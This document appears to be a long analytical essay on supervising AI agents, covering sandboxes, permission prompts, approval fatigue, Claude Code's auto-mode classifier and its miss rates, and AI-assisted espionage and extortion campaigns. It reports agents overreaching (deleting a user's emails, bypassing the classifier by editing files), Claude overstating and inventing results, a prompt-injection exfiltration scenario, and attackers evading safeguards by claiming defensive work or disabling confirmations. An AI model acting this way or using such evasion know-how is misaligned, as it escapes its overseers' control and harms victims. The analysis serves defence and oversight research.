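Those percentages are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real environment. The newest Claude models almost never attacked, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them.

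One result from this test supports the case for context limits. Claude Opus 4.8 filled its 1-million-token context before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 6%, a larger drop between those stages than other models showed. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have taken more unsanctioned actions if compaction had been on. The hard limit probably interrupted some long chains of actions, though only after a million tokens.

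### Limiting what an agent can reach

AISI told the agents which networks they could attack, and Yue told her agent to wait, but no software enforced either instruction. An access boundary doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If the software blocks connections to GitHub, an agent can't post there, even if it has mistakenly concluded that GitHub is part of the exercise.

AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges. It will also require a specific reason for giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these tests.

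Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and filters reduce the likelihood, but they sometimes fail. In one test of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7, the attack success rate was about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code misses about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions. An access boundary limits the damage when these defences fail.

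Anthropic's three main agent products use different boundaries:

| Design | What the agent's code can reach | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | The agent can't use files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions |
| Sandbox with approvals (Claude Code) | Files on the user's computer to read, the project folder to change, and approved servers | The user has to judge requests to go further |
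| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Folders that the user shares, and approved servers | The machine takes time to start, and a company's security software can't see inside it |

The temporary container protects best against notes left for later contexts, because its files disappear when the session ends. It also limits what the agent can do for the user. The bookkeeper could upload forty scans and download renamed copies, but the agent could not tidy the firm's folders every month.

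Claude Code runs on the user's own machine because a coding agent needs to work on the user's code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why Claude Code's sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out secret files, and without the file limit, it could easily escape the sandbox and connect to the network.

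Within the sandbox, the agent can work without requesting approval, which cut permission prompts in Anthropic's internal use by 84%. At that rate, the bookkeeper's forty-one prompts would fall to about seven, which should reduce approval fatigue. But the user still has to understand the remaining requests. Anthropic considers this workable for programmers, who can usually read the commands awaiting approval.

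It doesn't expect the same of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, so it chose a boundary that doesn't rely on their judgement. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user has shared, and the user's stored credentials stay outside it. In the original design, no part of the system was allowed to make an exception.

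Under that design, the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the software that runs the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, while the code that the agent executes still runs inside. The change had little effect on security, according to Anthropic, and Claude can now help the user fix the fault.

The isolation also limits what a company's own security team can monitor. Software that watches for attacks on employees' computers detects the virtual machine as a single program and can't inspect what happens in it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring.

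### Leaks through permitted paths

Claude carried out the deceived employee's request in 24 of 25 tries because it looked like ordinary work. The user had typed it, and Anthropic's filters had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing message that contained them.

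This also makes boundaries useful against misuse. A dishonest employee who made the same request would run into the same limits, because a boundary applies whatever the user intends.

A boundary protects only against what its designers thought to block. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of approved destinations included them. An outsider reported an attack in which Claude uploaded a user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The boundary allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic has since made it also check whose session each request belongs to. The company now treats approving an address as granting permission to use everything available there.

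Some earlier flaws in Claude Code let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a project, because the program read the project's settings before asking. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by making the program wait to read the settings until the user accepts.

In Anthropic's experience, well-established isolation software has held up, and the failures have come from the parts Anthropic built itself. This is a reason to be cautious about the boundaries in home-made scaffolds, because outsiders may never have tested the code.

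### Harm within permitted access

Boundaries can't stop an agent from doing harm with access it needs for its work. AISI's agents reached GitHub through internet access that AISI had given them, without breaking out of their sandbox. Yue's agent had permission to delete emails. A boundary around Claude Cowork's shared folder keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer, but the agent can still ruin the files in that folder.

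Narrower permissions sometimes help. Claude Cowork can share a folder so that the agent can read and change files but not delete them. A similar setting for email would have saved Yue's messages and still let the agent suggest what to remove. The bookkeeper could let the agent draft the email to the accountant but not send it, which would add a step each month.

Restricting an agent's permissions works when the harmful action is of a different kind from the useful one. For example, an agent can be allowed to sort files but not delete them, or to draft messages but not send them. But if a bookkeeper wants false dates on forty receipts, the agent needs only permission to rename files, which it would also need to date them correctly. Limiting the folders or network addresses it can access doesn't prevent it from entering false dates.

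Similarly, the agent used to defraud several hundred pensioners has to read replies and email people outside the organisation, as a sales team's agent does. Limiting how many strangers an agent can contact in a day would reduce the scale of the fraud, but the limit would also apply to the sales team. At 20 a day, the fraudster could still reach 300 pensioners in 15 days.

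## How well people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

When a harmful action needs the same permissions as a useful one, an access boundary can't separate them, so a person has to judge each case and notice the harmful ones. A fraudster may knowingly approve the steps of their own fraud, but even a well-meaning supervisor can only stop actions they recognise as dangerous. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often well-meaning supervisors stopped dangerous actions. They did so about one time in seven in one experiment and about three times in five in the other.

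### One dangerous command in a coding session

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment comparing the classifier with people. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

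Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

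Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but 5% of those it missed. Perhaps the same dangerous commands were hard for both to recognise.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

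With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The setting raises bigger doubts. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. Someone might have noticed the command and reasonably approved it, which the study would have counted as a miss. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported a product change it was announcing.

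Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous actions. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start and the end. The decline might be partly a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts had been clicking through quickly from the start.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to this. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users followed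 that advice, the manual group would include riskier work, which could explain some of the gap.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this could simply mean that most requests are fine. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they engage much more with a proposal for a whole task than with a request to run one command. They may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, though, rather than because it is dangerous.

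Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

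Being careful in general doesn't seem to prevent careless approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was more common among developers who gave their agents more autonomy and among those who knew of security or privacy incidents. The survey doesn't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and have more approval prompts to answer.

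A permission prompt also holds up work that the developer wants finished, whereas a code review can wait until the developer has time for it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depended on time pressure, trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the likely consequences. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may keep approving only because they are tired.

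### Prompts that hide the consequences

A fully attentive person can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show what will happen. Many commands run other code. For example, an agent might propose the standard command for clearing out a project's temporary files and rebuilding it. Depending on the project's build instructions, this might delete only files that the computer can recreate, or it might delete the source code, and the prompt would be identical either way.

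In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this problem to test automated approvers. They wrote 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Six existing systems, most of which judged only text, failed to prevent the harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks.

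The paper's own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the approver a short report of its effects. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace. Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins.

No people took part in this test, but a person who reads only the command has the same problem as a program that does. Some programmers would check the build instructions, but that takes far longer than clicking a button. A report of the command's effects would help them more than another warning to be careful. Such a report is less useful for actions that affect the outside world. Caper switches off network access during the trial run because it can't undo anything that has left the machine. The bookkeeper's agent could rename forty receipts in a sealed copy for the bookkeeper to inspect, but it couldn't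 take back an email sent to the accountant as a trial.

### Automation bias

Researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, long before coding agents existed. This bias leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows the system's bad advice. Approving an agent's dangerous command resembles an error of commission. Auto mode makes errors of omission more likely, because a user may assume that anything the classifier lets through is safe.

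Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, reviewed this research and 41 policies that require human oversight of official decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Automation bias persists even after training, and having a reviewer can create a false sense of security. Green has also pointed out that reviewers often have tight schedules and many cases, in comments reported by Hindi (2025) for the University of Michigan.

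Official decisions differ from permission prompts, partly because a civil servant reviewing a risk score may never find out whether it was right, while a programmer can often check what a command did. But human review can create a false sense of security in both cases. If a reviewer approves actions without checking them, a company that counts every approval as a check will overestimate its protection.

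### Better results from people with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people were much better supervisors. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each oversaw a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or rejected each action themselves. They stopped about 60% of the actions that overreached, letting through 96 of 238. A second group had a model review the actions. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never".

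Advance rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and about 15 points less than the automated review. Most participants didn't use the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

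The difference between 60% and 13.6% probably has several causes. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were out of bounds, which gave participants reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also had at most 18 prompts, described in everyday language, and had just practised judging examples of each kind of consequence. Real work resembles Anthropic's study in that dangerous actions are rare, but it is closer to Yan's when the supervisor understands each request.

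The two experiments also measured slightly different things. Some of Yan's participants may have approved an extra action because they were happy for the agent to take it, so 60% is a rough measure of how well people spot dangerous actions.

Yan's results also count against asking less often, the simplest remedy for fatigue. The advance rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people approved more of the overreach. They may have felt that the matter was already under control because they had chosen to be asked. Eighteen prompts may also have been too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting the number couldn't help much.

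### How automated approval works

Auto mode hands the approval decision to a software classifier, which doesn't get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions go through without review, including reading files, anything covered by the user's narrower "allow" rules, and edits inside the project folder. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

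The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

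The second stage makes auto mode less annoying but also less strict. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. The whole system missed 17% of overeager actions in real sessions, but the sample had only 52 such actions, of which it missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

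In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

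Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, writing 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were clearing out old branches of a project, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting leftover files. An agent asked to cancel "my job" might find several jobs with similar names, some belonging to other people.

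The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones. Some of these never reached the classifier. When agents couldn't find the usual command, they often got the same effect by editing a file in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

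Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous cases. They also tested an early version of the classifier, in April 2026. Anthropic later gave it more information about the projects it protects, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% in a test with the safety company Apollo Research.

| Reviewer | Cases | Share stopped |
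| --- | --- | --- |
| People (Anthropic) | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | The same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 83% |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | Unauthorised actions in 128 ambiguous tasks | 19% |
| People approving every action (Yan) | 238 actions beyond the user's request | 60% |

The classifier is clearly better than a tired person at recognising a command that is dangerous in almost any setting. None of these studies gave people and auto mode the same ambiguous cases, so it's unclear which would do better on those. The owner of a job has the advantage of knowing which job is theirs and what they meant by "clean up", while the classifier has to infer this from a few messages. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems. Its August study compared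 the classifier with typical review, which is often not careful.

### What ten checks add up to

A reviewer who misses most harmful steps can still have a good chance of catching at least one in a long series, if each step is caught independently. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful steps has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.864^10) of catching at least one of ten. At the 5% rate for testers who had already seen 50 prompts, the chance is about 40%.

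Both figures assume independence, which the experiment couldn't test because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An average of 13.6% could mean that every reviewer has the same modest chance of catching a dangerous command each time, or that a few people read every prompt properly and the rest read none.

| How reviewers might differ | Chance of catching one step | Chance of catching at least one in ten |
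| --- | --- | --- |
| All catch 13.6% of harmful steps | 13.6% | 77% |
| A fifth catch half, the others 4.5% | 13.6% | About 50% |
| 13.6% catch every step, the others none | 13.6% | 13.6% |

In the last row, nine more checks add nothing, because they all go to the same inattentive person. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Misunderstandings, including the classifier's, also tend to carry over from one step to the next. If the classifier wrongly treats a user as having agreed to delete other people's files, it will probably make the same mistake for each file.

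When a person rejects an action, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal, and Claude Code encourages it to find a safer one. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people reject an entire approach as well as a single action.

The harm also depends on how many dangerous actions go through before the first catch. Suppose a line hidden in a scanned receipt tricks the bookkeeper's agent into emailing all eight clients' folders to a stranger, one at a time. If the bookkeeper has a 13.6% chance of catching each email and stops the agent at the first catch, the agent will send more than four folders on average. About 31% of the time, it will send all eight.

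If the agent puts everything in one email, the only check fails 86.4% of the time. Catching a later step doesn't retrieve the folders. The calculation for ten steps is therefore reassuring only when the early steps do little harm or are reversible.

### Steps, plans, interruptions and irreversible acts

Approving every step is in theory the most thorough form of supervision, but it gives the reviewer the least time for each decision. It also doesn't suit long tasks. A participant in the research for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

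Zhou and colleagues tested a compromise between checking everything and checking only the result. Their method places checkpoints where they should save the most time, weighing the burden of each interruption against the work a person would have to redo if an error went unnoticed. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this to checking at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The method is designed for mistakes that someone can fix by redoing the work. An action that nobody can undo needs a checkpoint beforehand, however much time that takes.

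People seem to pay attention when they are asked to approve a plan. The bookkeeper can see from a plan that the agent intends to email a stranger, a detail that might be easy to miss in the forty-first prompt. But Anthropic's 39% rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans users catch. After approval, the agent may also run into something that wasn't in the plan, such as the malicious line in the receipt.

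In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching and have only changed how they supervise.

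That may be partly right, but not every interruption is a safety check. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Watching also becomes less practical as agents work for longer. Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will follow every command for that long.

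For the same study, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through other companies' software, which gives a rough idea of how much supervision there is outside Claude Code. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Being involved could also mean much less than approving the action.

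Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible. This is the best argument for a fourth arrangement, in which the agent stops for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. A person would then have about eight decisions to make per 1,000 tool calls. In half an hour, they could give each decision nearly four minutes, compared with less than two seconds if every call needed approval. The bookkeeper would not be asked about the renaming and would have time to read the email properly.

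This arrangement relies on the software recognising which actions are irreversible. That is easy when the agent has a dedicated tool for sending email, because the scaffold can require approval each time. It is much harder with a shell command that may delete or upload files, depending on code the prompt doesn't show. The 0.8% figure is Claude's estimate from the text surrounding each call, so it could miss the same hidden effects.

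Some harmful work would never trigger a prompt. If an agent puts the wrong dates on forty receipts, nothing irreversible happens until somebody relies on them. Yan's advance rules also showed that fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. The remaining prompts have to describe the consequence clearly and give the person time to think about it. Before the email is sent, for example, the prompt has to show the bookkeeper the recipient's address and the list of attached folders.

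## When the person supervising is the one misusing the model

A prompt that shows the recipient's address and the attached folders helps an honest bookkeeper catch a mistake, but it also helps a dishonest one who is selling the folders check that they are going to the right buyer.

Human checkpoints prevent misuse only if the reviewer wants to stop the harmful steps. When the reviewer is the person who ordered the harm, the chance that they will stop any step is zero, however many steps there are. The checkpoints slow the criminal down somewhat, but they may also make the crime more likely to succeed, because a person who reads each step can correct the model's errors.

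### Who else could object

A bookkeeper who wants an agent to put false dates on forty receipts to deceive the tax office will approve every false date. The firm that deployed the agent might object if someone else reviews the agent's work, but a fraudster working alone has no colleague to review it.

The provider has to work out from the text what the user is doing, and a request to put dates in file names looks the same whether the dates are right or wrong. The tax office, a third party, can compare the receipts with other records, but only after the agent has finished.

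So when the user is the adversary, having "a human in the loop" is reassuring only if the human is someone else.

### Agents that are easier to steer

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend "language agents", which combine a language model with text files holding the agent's goals, beliefs and plans. A scaffold with persistent memory provides roughly the same thing.

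They worry that people might lose control of a very capable AI. Many older systems learned from a mathematical reward, which is easy to get wrong. Researchers once rewarded a system for the height of the bottom of a red brick, hoping it would learn to stack red bricks on blue ones, but it learned to flip the red brick over. People can tell a language agent to stack the bricks. They can also read its plans, which are in ordinary language, and stop the dangerous ones.

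Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to an earlier estimate by Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) to get about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe if someone builds AGI. They think language agents greatly reduce the first and third probabilities and moderately reduce the second. If the first and third are divided by ten and the second by two, the total falls to about 0.05%. With smaller reductions, it falls to 1.9%. They offer these figures as illustrations and expressly leave out catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

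Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts most of this and argues that it creates a different danger:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. If so, people are more likely to build harmful AI systems, and the strategy will probably do more harm than good.

Defenders of language agents can hardly deny the first step, since it is their own claim, and the second follows naturally. The third contains two claims. One is that harmful systems become more likely, which is plausible because criminals and hostile governments have strong reasons to build them. The other is that the harm outweighs the good. Yum argues for this on the grounds that some harms are irreversible, that criminals skip the testing and regulation that slow down useful products, and that causing harm is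 easier than sustaining a benefit. Yum acknowledges that these considerations are speculative.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be a trade-off but disputes the overall verdict. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, depend on technology that will probably arrive with or without language agents, so a fair comparison would count only the difference that easier alignment makes. Yum also omits catastrophe from loss of control, the main harm language agents are supposed to prevent.

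Kirk-Giannini's objection seems right about the overall balance. But the case against relying on the user's checkpoint depends only on the weaker claim that an agent good at following instructions will also be good at following a criminal's.

Yum also argues that an organisation that wanted to build a weapon with AI might hesitate for fear of unintended errors, and that being able to read the agent's plans would reassure it. Readable plans would therefore make a dishonest supervisor more confident in using a dangerous agent, even though they also let an honest supervisor stop one.

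Yum doubts that giving these agents only to responsible people, or training them to refuse harmful requests, will work for long, because people steal software, pretend to be trustworthy and find ways around refusals. Training a model to refuse still matters, since the model then no longer simply carries out its user's intentions, and a criminal has to deceive it as well as direct it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

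In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

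The operators had built a scaffold that divided each attack into technical tasks for sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be doing defensive security work. A limit on any one context would have made little difference, because the scaffold stored the state of each attack outside the model and combined results from many sessions. Work could therefore continue over several days without anyone having to reconstruct the earlier progress.

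According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the larger decisions. They approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of which data to take. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

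At these checkpoints, the agents stopped, a person reviewed their findings, and the work continued only if the person agreed. The checkpoints resemble the arrangement in which an agent asks for approval only before its most consequential actions. They let the attackers save their attention for the decisions that mattered, just as that arrangement does for an honest user.

### How much one person could direct

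Anthropic gives two examples of how the work divided between the AI and a human operator. The ratios below follow from its figures.

| Work | AI's time | Person's time | Lowest and highest ratio | Ratio if longer work needs longer review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a weakness and gaining access | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 6 to 120 | 24 to 30 |
| Extracting and sorting stolen data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 6 to 72 | 18 to 24 |

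The extreme ratios come from pairing the shortest AI time with the longest review, which gives 6 to 1 (one hour to ten minutes), or the longest AI time with the shortest review, which gives 120 to 1 (four hours to two minutes). If longer jobs also take longer to review, the ratio stays between about 18 and 30 to 1.

The ratio is roughly the number of agents one person can keep busy at once. At 24 to 1, someone who spent an eight-hour day only reviewing could direct 192 hours of AI work.

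The person may achieve more or less than 24 skilled hackers would, because an hour of AI work might accomplish more than an hour of human work, or the agent might spend it pursuing a false lead. The two examples also leave out much of what people did. Anthropic estimates that human operators supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. If the operators would otherwise have done everything themselves, each did the work of five to ten people.

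This fits an estimate by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein says the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. He also says that building the scaffold was the hardest part and that people did it.

Building the scaffold is mostly one-off work, so the leverage grows with the number of targets. Suppose the scaffold takes 400 hours to build and each target then takes two hours of human time. The average is about 15 hours per target with 30 targets and a little over three with 300. Building the scaffold may also take less time now than it did then, because attackers can download public scaffolds that do much of the same work.

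The approvals themselves did little to limit the attackers. If each of 30 targets counted as one campaign and needed four to six decisions, there would be 120 to 180 decisions. At 2 to 20 minutes each, they would take one person 4 to 60 hours. The real total was probably lower, since the attackers broke into only a handful of targets and would have had fewer decisions to make about the rest.

The campaign would have been much slower if a person had approved every action. At its busiest, it made several requests a second. If each approval took ten seconds, keeping up with two requests a second would have taken 20 people. But the operators decided how often the agents stopped for approval, and they had no reason to require it for every action.

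Some evidence suggests that the human work limited the campaign's pace. According to CyberScoop, the logs showed activity mostly between nine and six, with none at weekends. An agent that can work for a few hours between reviews still has to stop when nobody comes back to review it. The operators may have preferred office hours, but the pattern is also what we would expect if human checkpoints slowed the campaign. They seem to have limited the hours the group worked but not what it was willing to do.

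### What held the attackers back

The model's unreliability also got in the attackers' way. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check what it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

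When the user is honest, human review catches the agent's harmful mistakes. Here it helped remove mistakes that were getting in the attackers' way. Better models will need less of this checking, and attackers have begun to automate it. In a later operation that Anthropic disrupted, software retested the agents' findings before adding them to a report. In another, sub-agents assessed findings from several models.

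The second obstacle was the provider. The attackers got started by claiming to do defensive work, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

An attacker who automates thousands of requests can be easier to notice than one who asks a few questions. But the provider has to recognise the requests as part of an attack, which is harder when stolen access keys make them appear to come from a legitimate customer. In this campaign, some of the intrusions had also succeeded before the campaign was detected.

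A provider can monitor only the models it runs. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to use Claude when it could have used a private model, and suggested that the group may have wanted attention. If the group had used a private model, no one would have had the chance to intervene that Anthropic had.

### Doubts about the evidence

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and had access to the logs. It inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, and didn't publish enough for outsiders to repeat the calculation.

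The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to check whether someone has attacked them. The Stack reported similar complaints that the report did not include these traces or evidence of who was responsible. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others.

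Beaumont also pointed out that the attackers used familiar tools. In Ars Technica, Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get such good results from models that often frustrated everyone else. Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded.

The objection that the attack used familiar tools bears on whether it was technically new, but much less on the value of human supervision. If an AI can operate ordinary tools with few approvals, the attacker saves labour without inventing anything. The attacker can also benefit from automation when the success rate is low. If automation allows ten times as many break-in attempts but halves each attempt's chance of success, the attacker can still expect five times as many successes.

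Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised a more important concern, that outsiders didn't know how often people had to step in or how reliable the AI's work was. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked the output or sent the model back to work. If people made many more corrections that Anthropic couldn't see, the leverage would be lower than its examples suggest.

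Later evidence makes the basic account more plausible, though it doesn't confirm the percentage. The logs that Cisco Talos studied in 2026, for instance, came from the criminals' own machines and included a toolkit that ran attacks without human involvement.

### From close direction to orchestration

Anthropic had described an earlier case in its *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025. Within about a month, one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it unless paid a ransom, sometimes of more than $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, choose which data to take and decide how much to demand.

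The criminal also removed a checkpoint. Anthropic's simulated summary of one of the sessions records that the user had "disabled confirmations". A permission prompt is a poor defence against a user who can switch it off. Even if the prompts had stayed on, the criminal would have approved the same actions, only more slowly.

In November, Anthropic contrasted the two cases and described people in the earlier one as "very much still in the loop". But according to OODA Loop, Klein described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end" at the time of the August report. Both descriptions could be true if one person set the goals and kept directing the work while Claude carried it out. Readers can therefore learn little from the phrase "in the loop" about who is doing what.

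Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Less human supervision had become common among them. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it. People typically chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

| Case | What people did | Reach |
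| --- | --- | --- |
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | One person directed the operation | At least 17 organisations in about a month |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | Chose targets and approved the main escalations | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Russian espionage, reported September 2026 | Made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted |
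| Lone political hacker, reported September 2026 | Directed a system of sub-agents with little supervision | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Member of a criminal network, reported September 2026 | Left nearly all the work to agents | Login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |

The table doesn't show a steady rise in harm as supervision falls. The closely directed extortion case affected more organisations than the more autonomous espionage campaign breached. In its 2026 report, Anthropic also says that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it describes. Autonomy lets one person attempt more, but the damage also depends on whom they attack and what they find.

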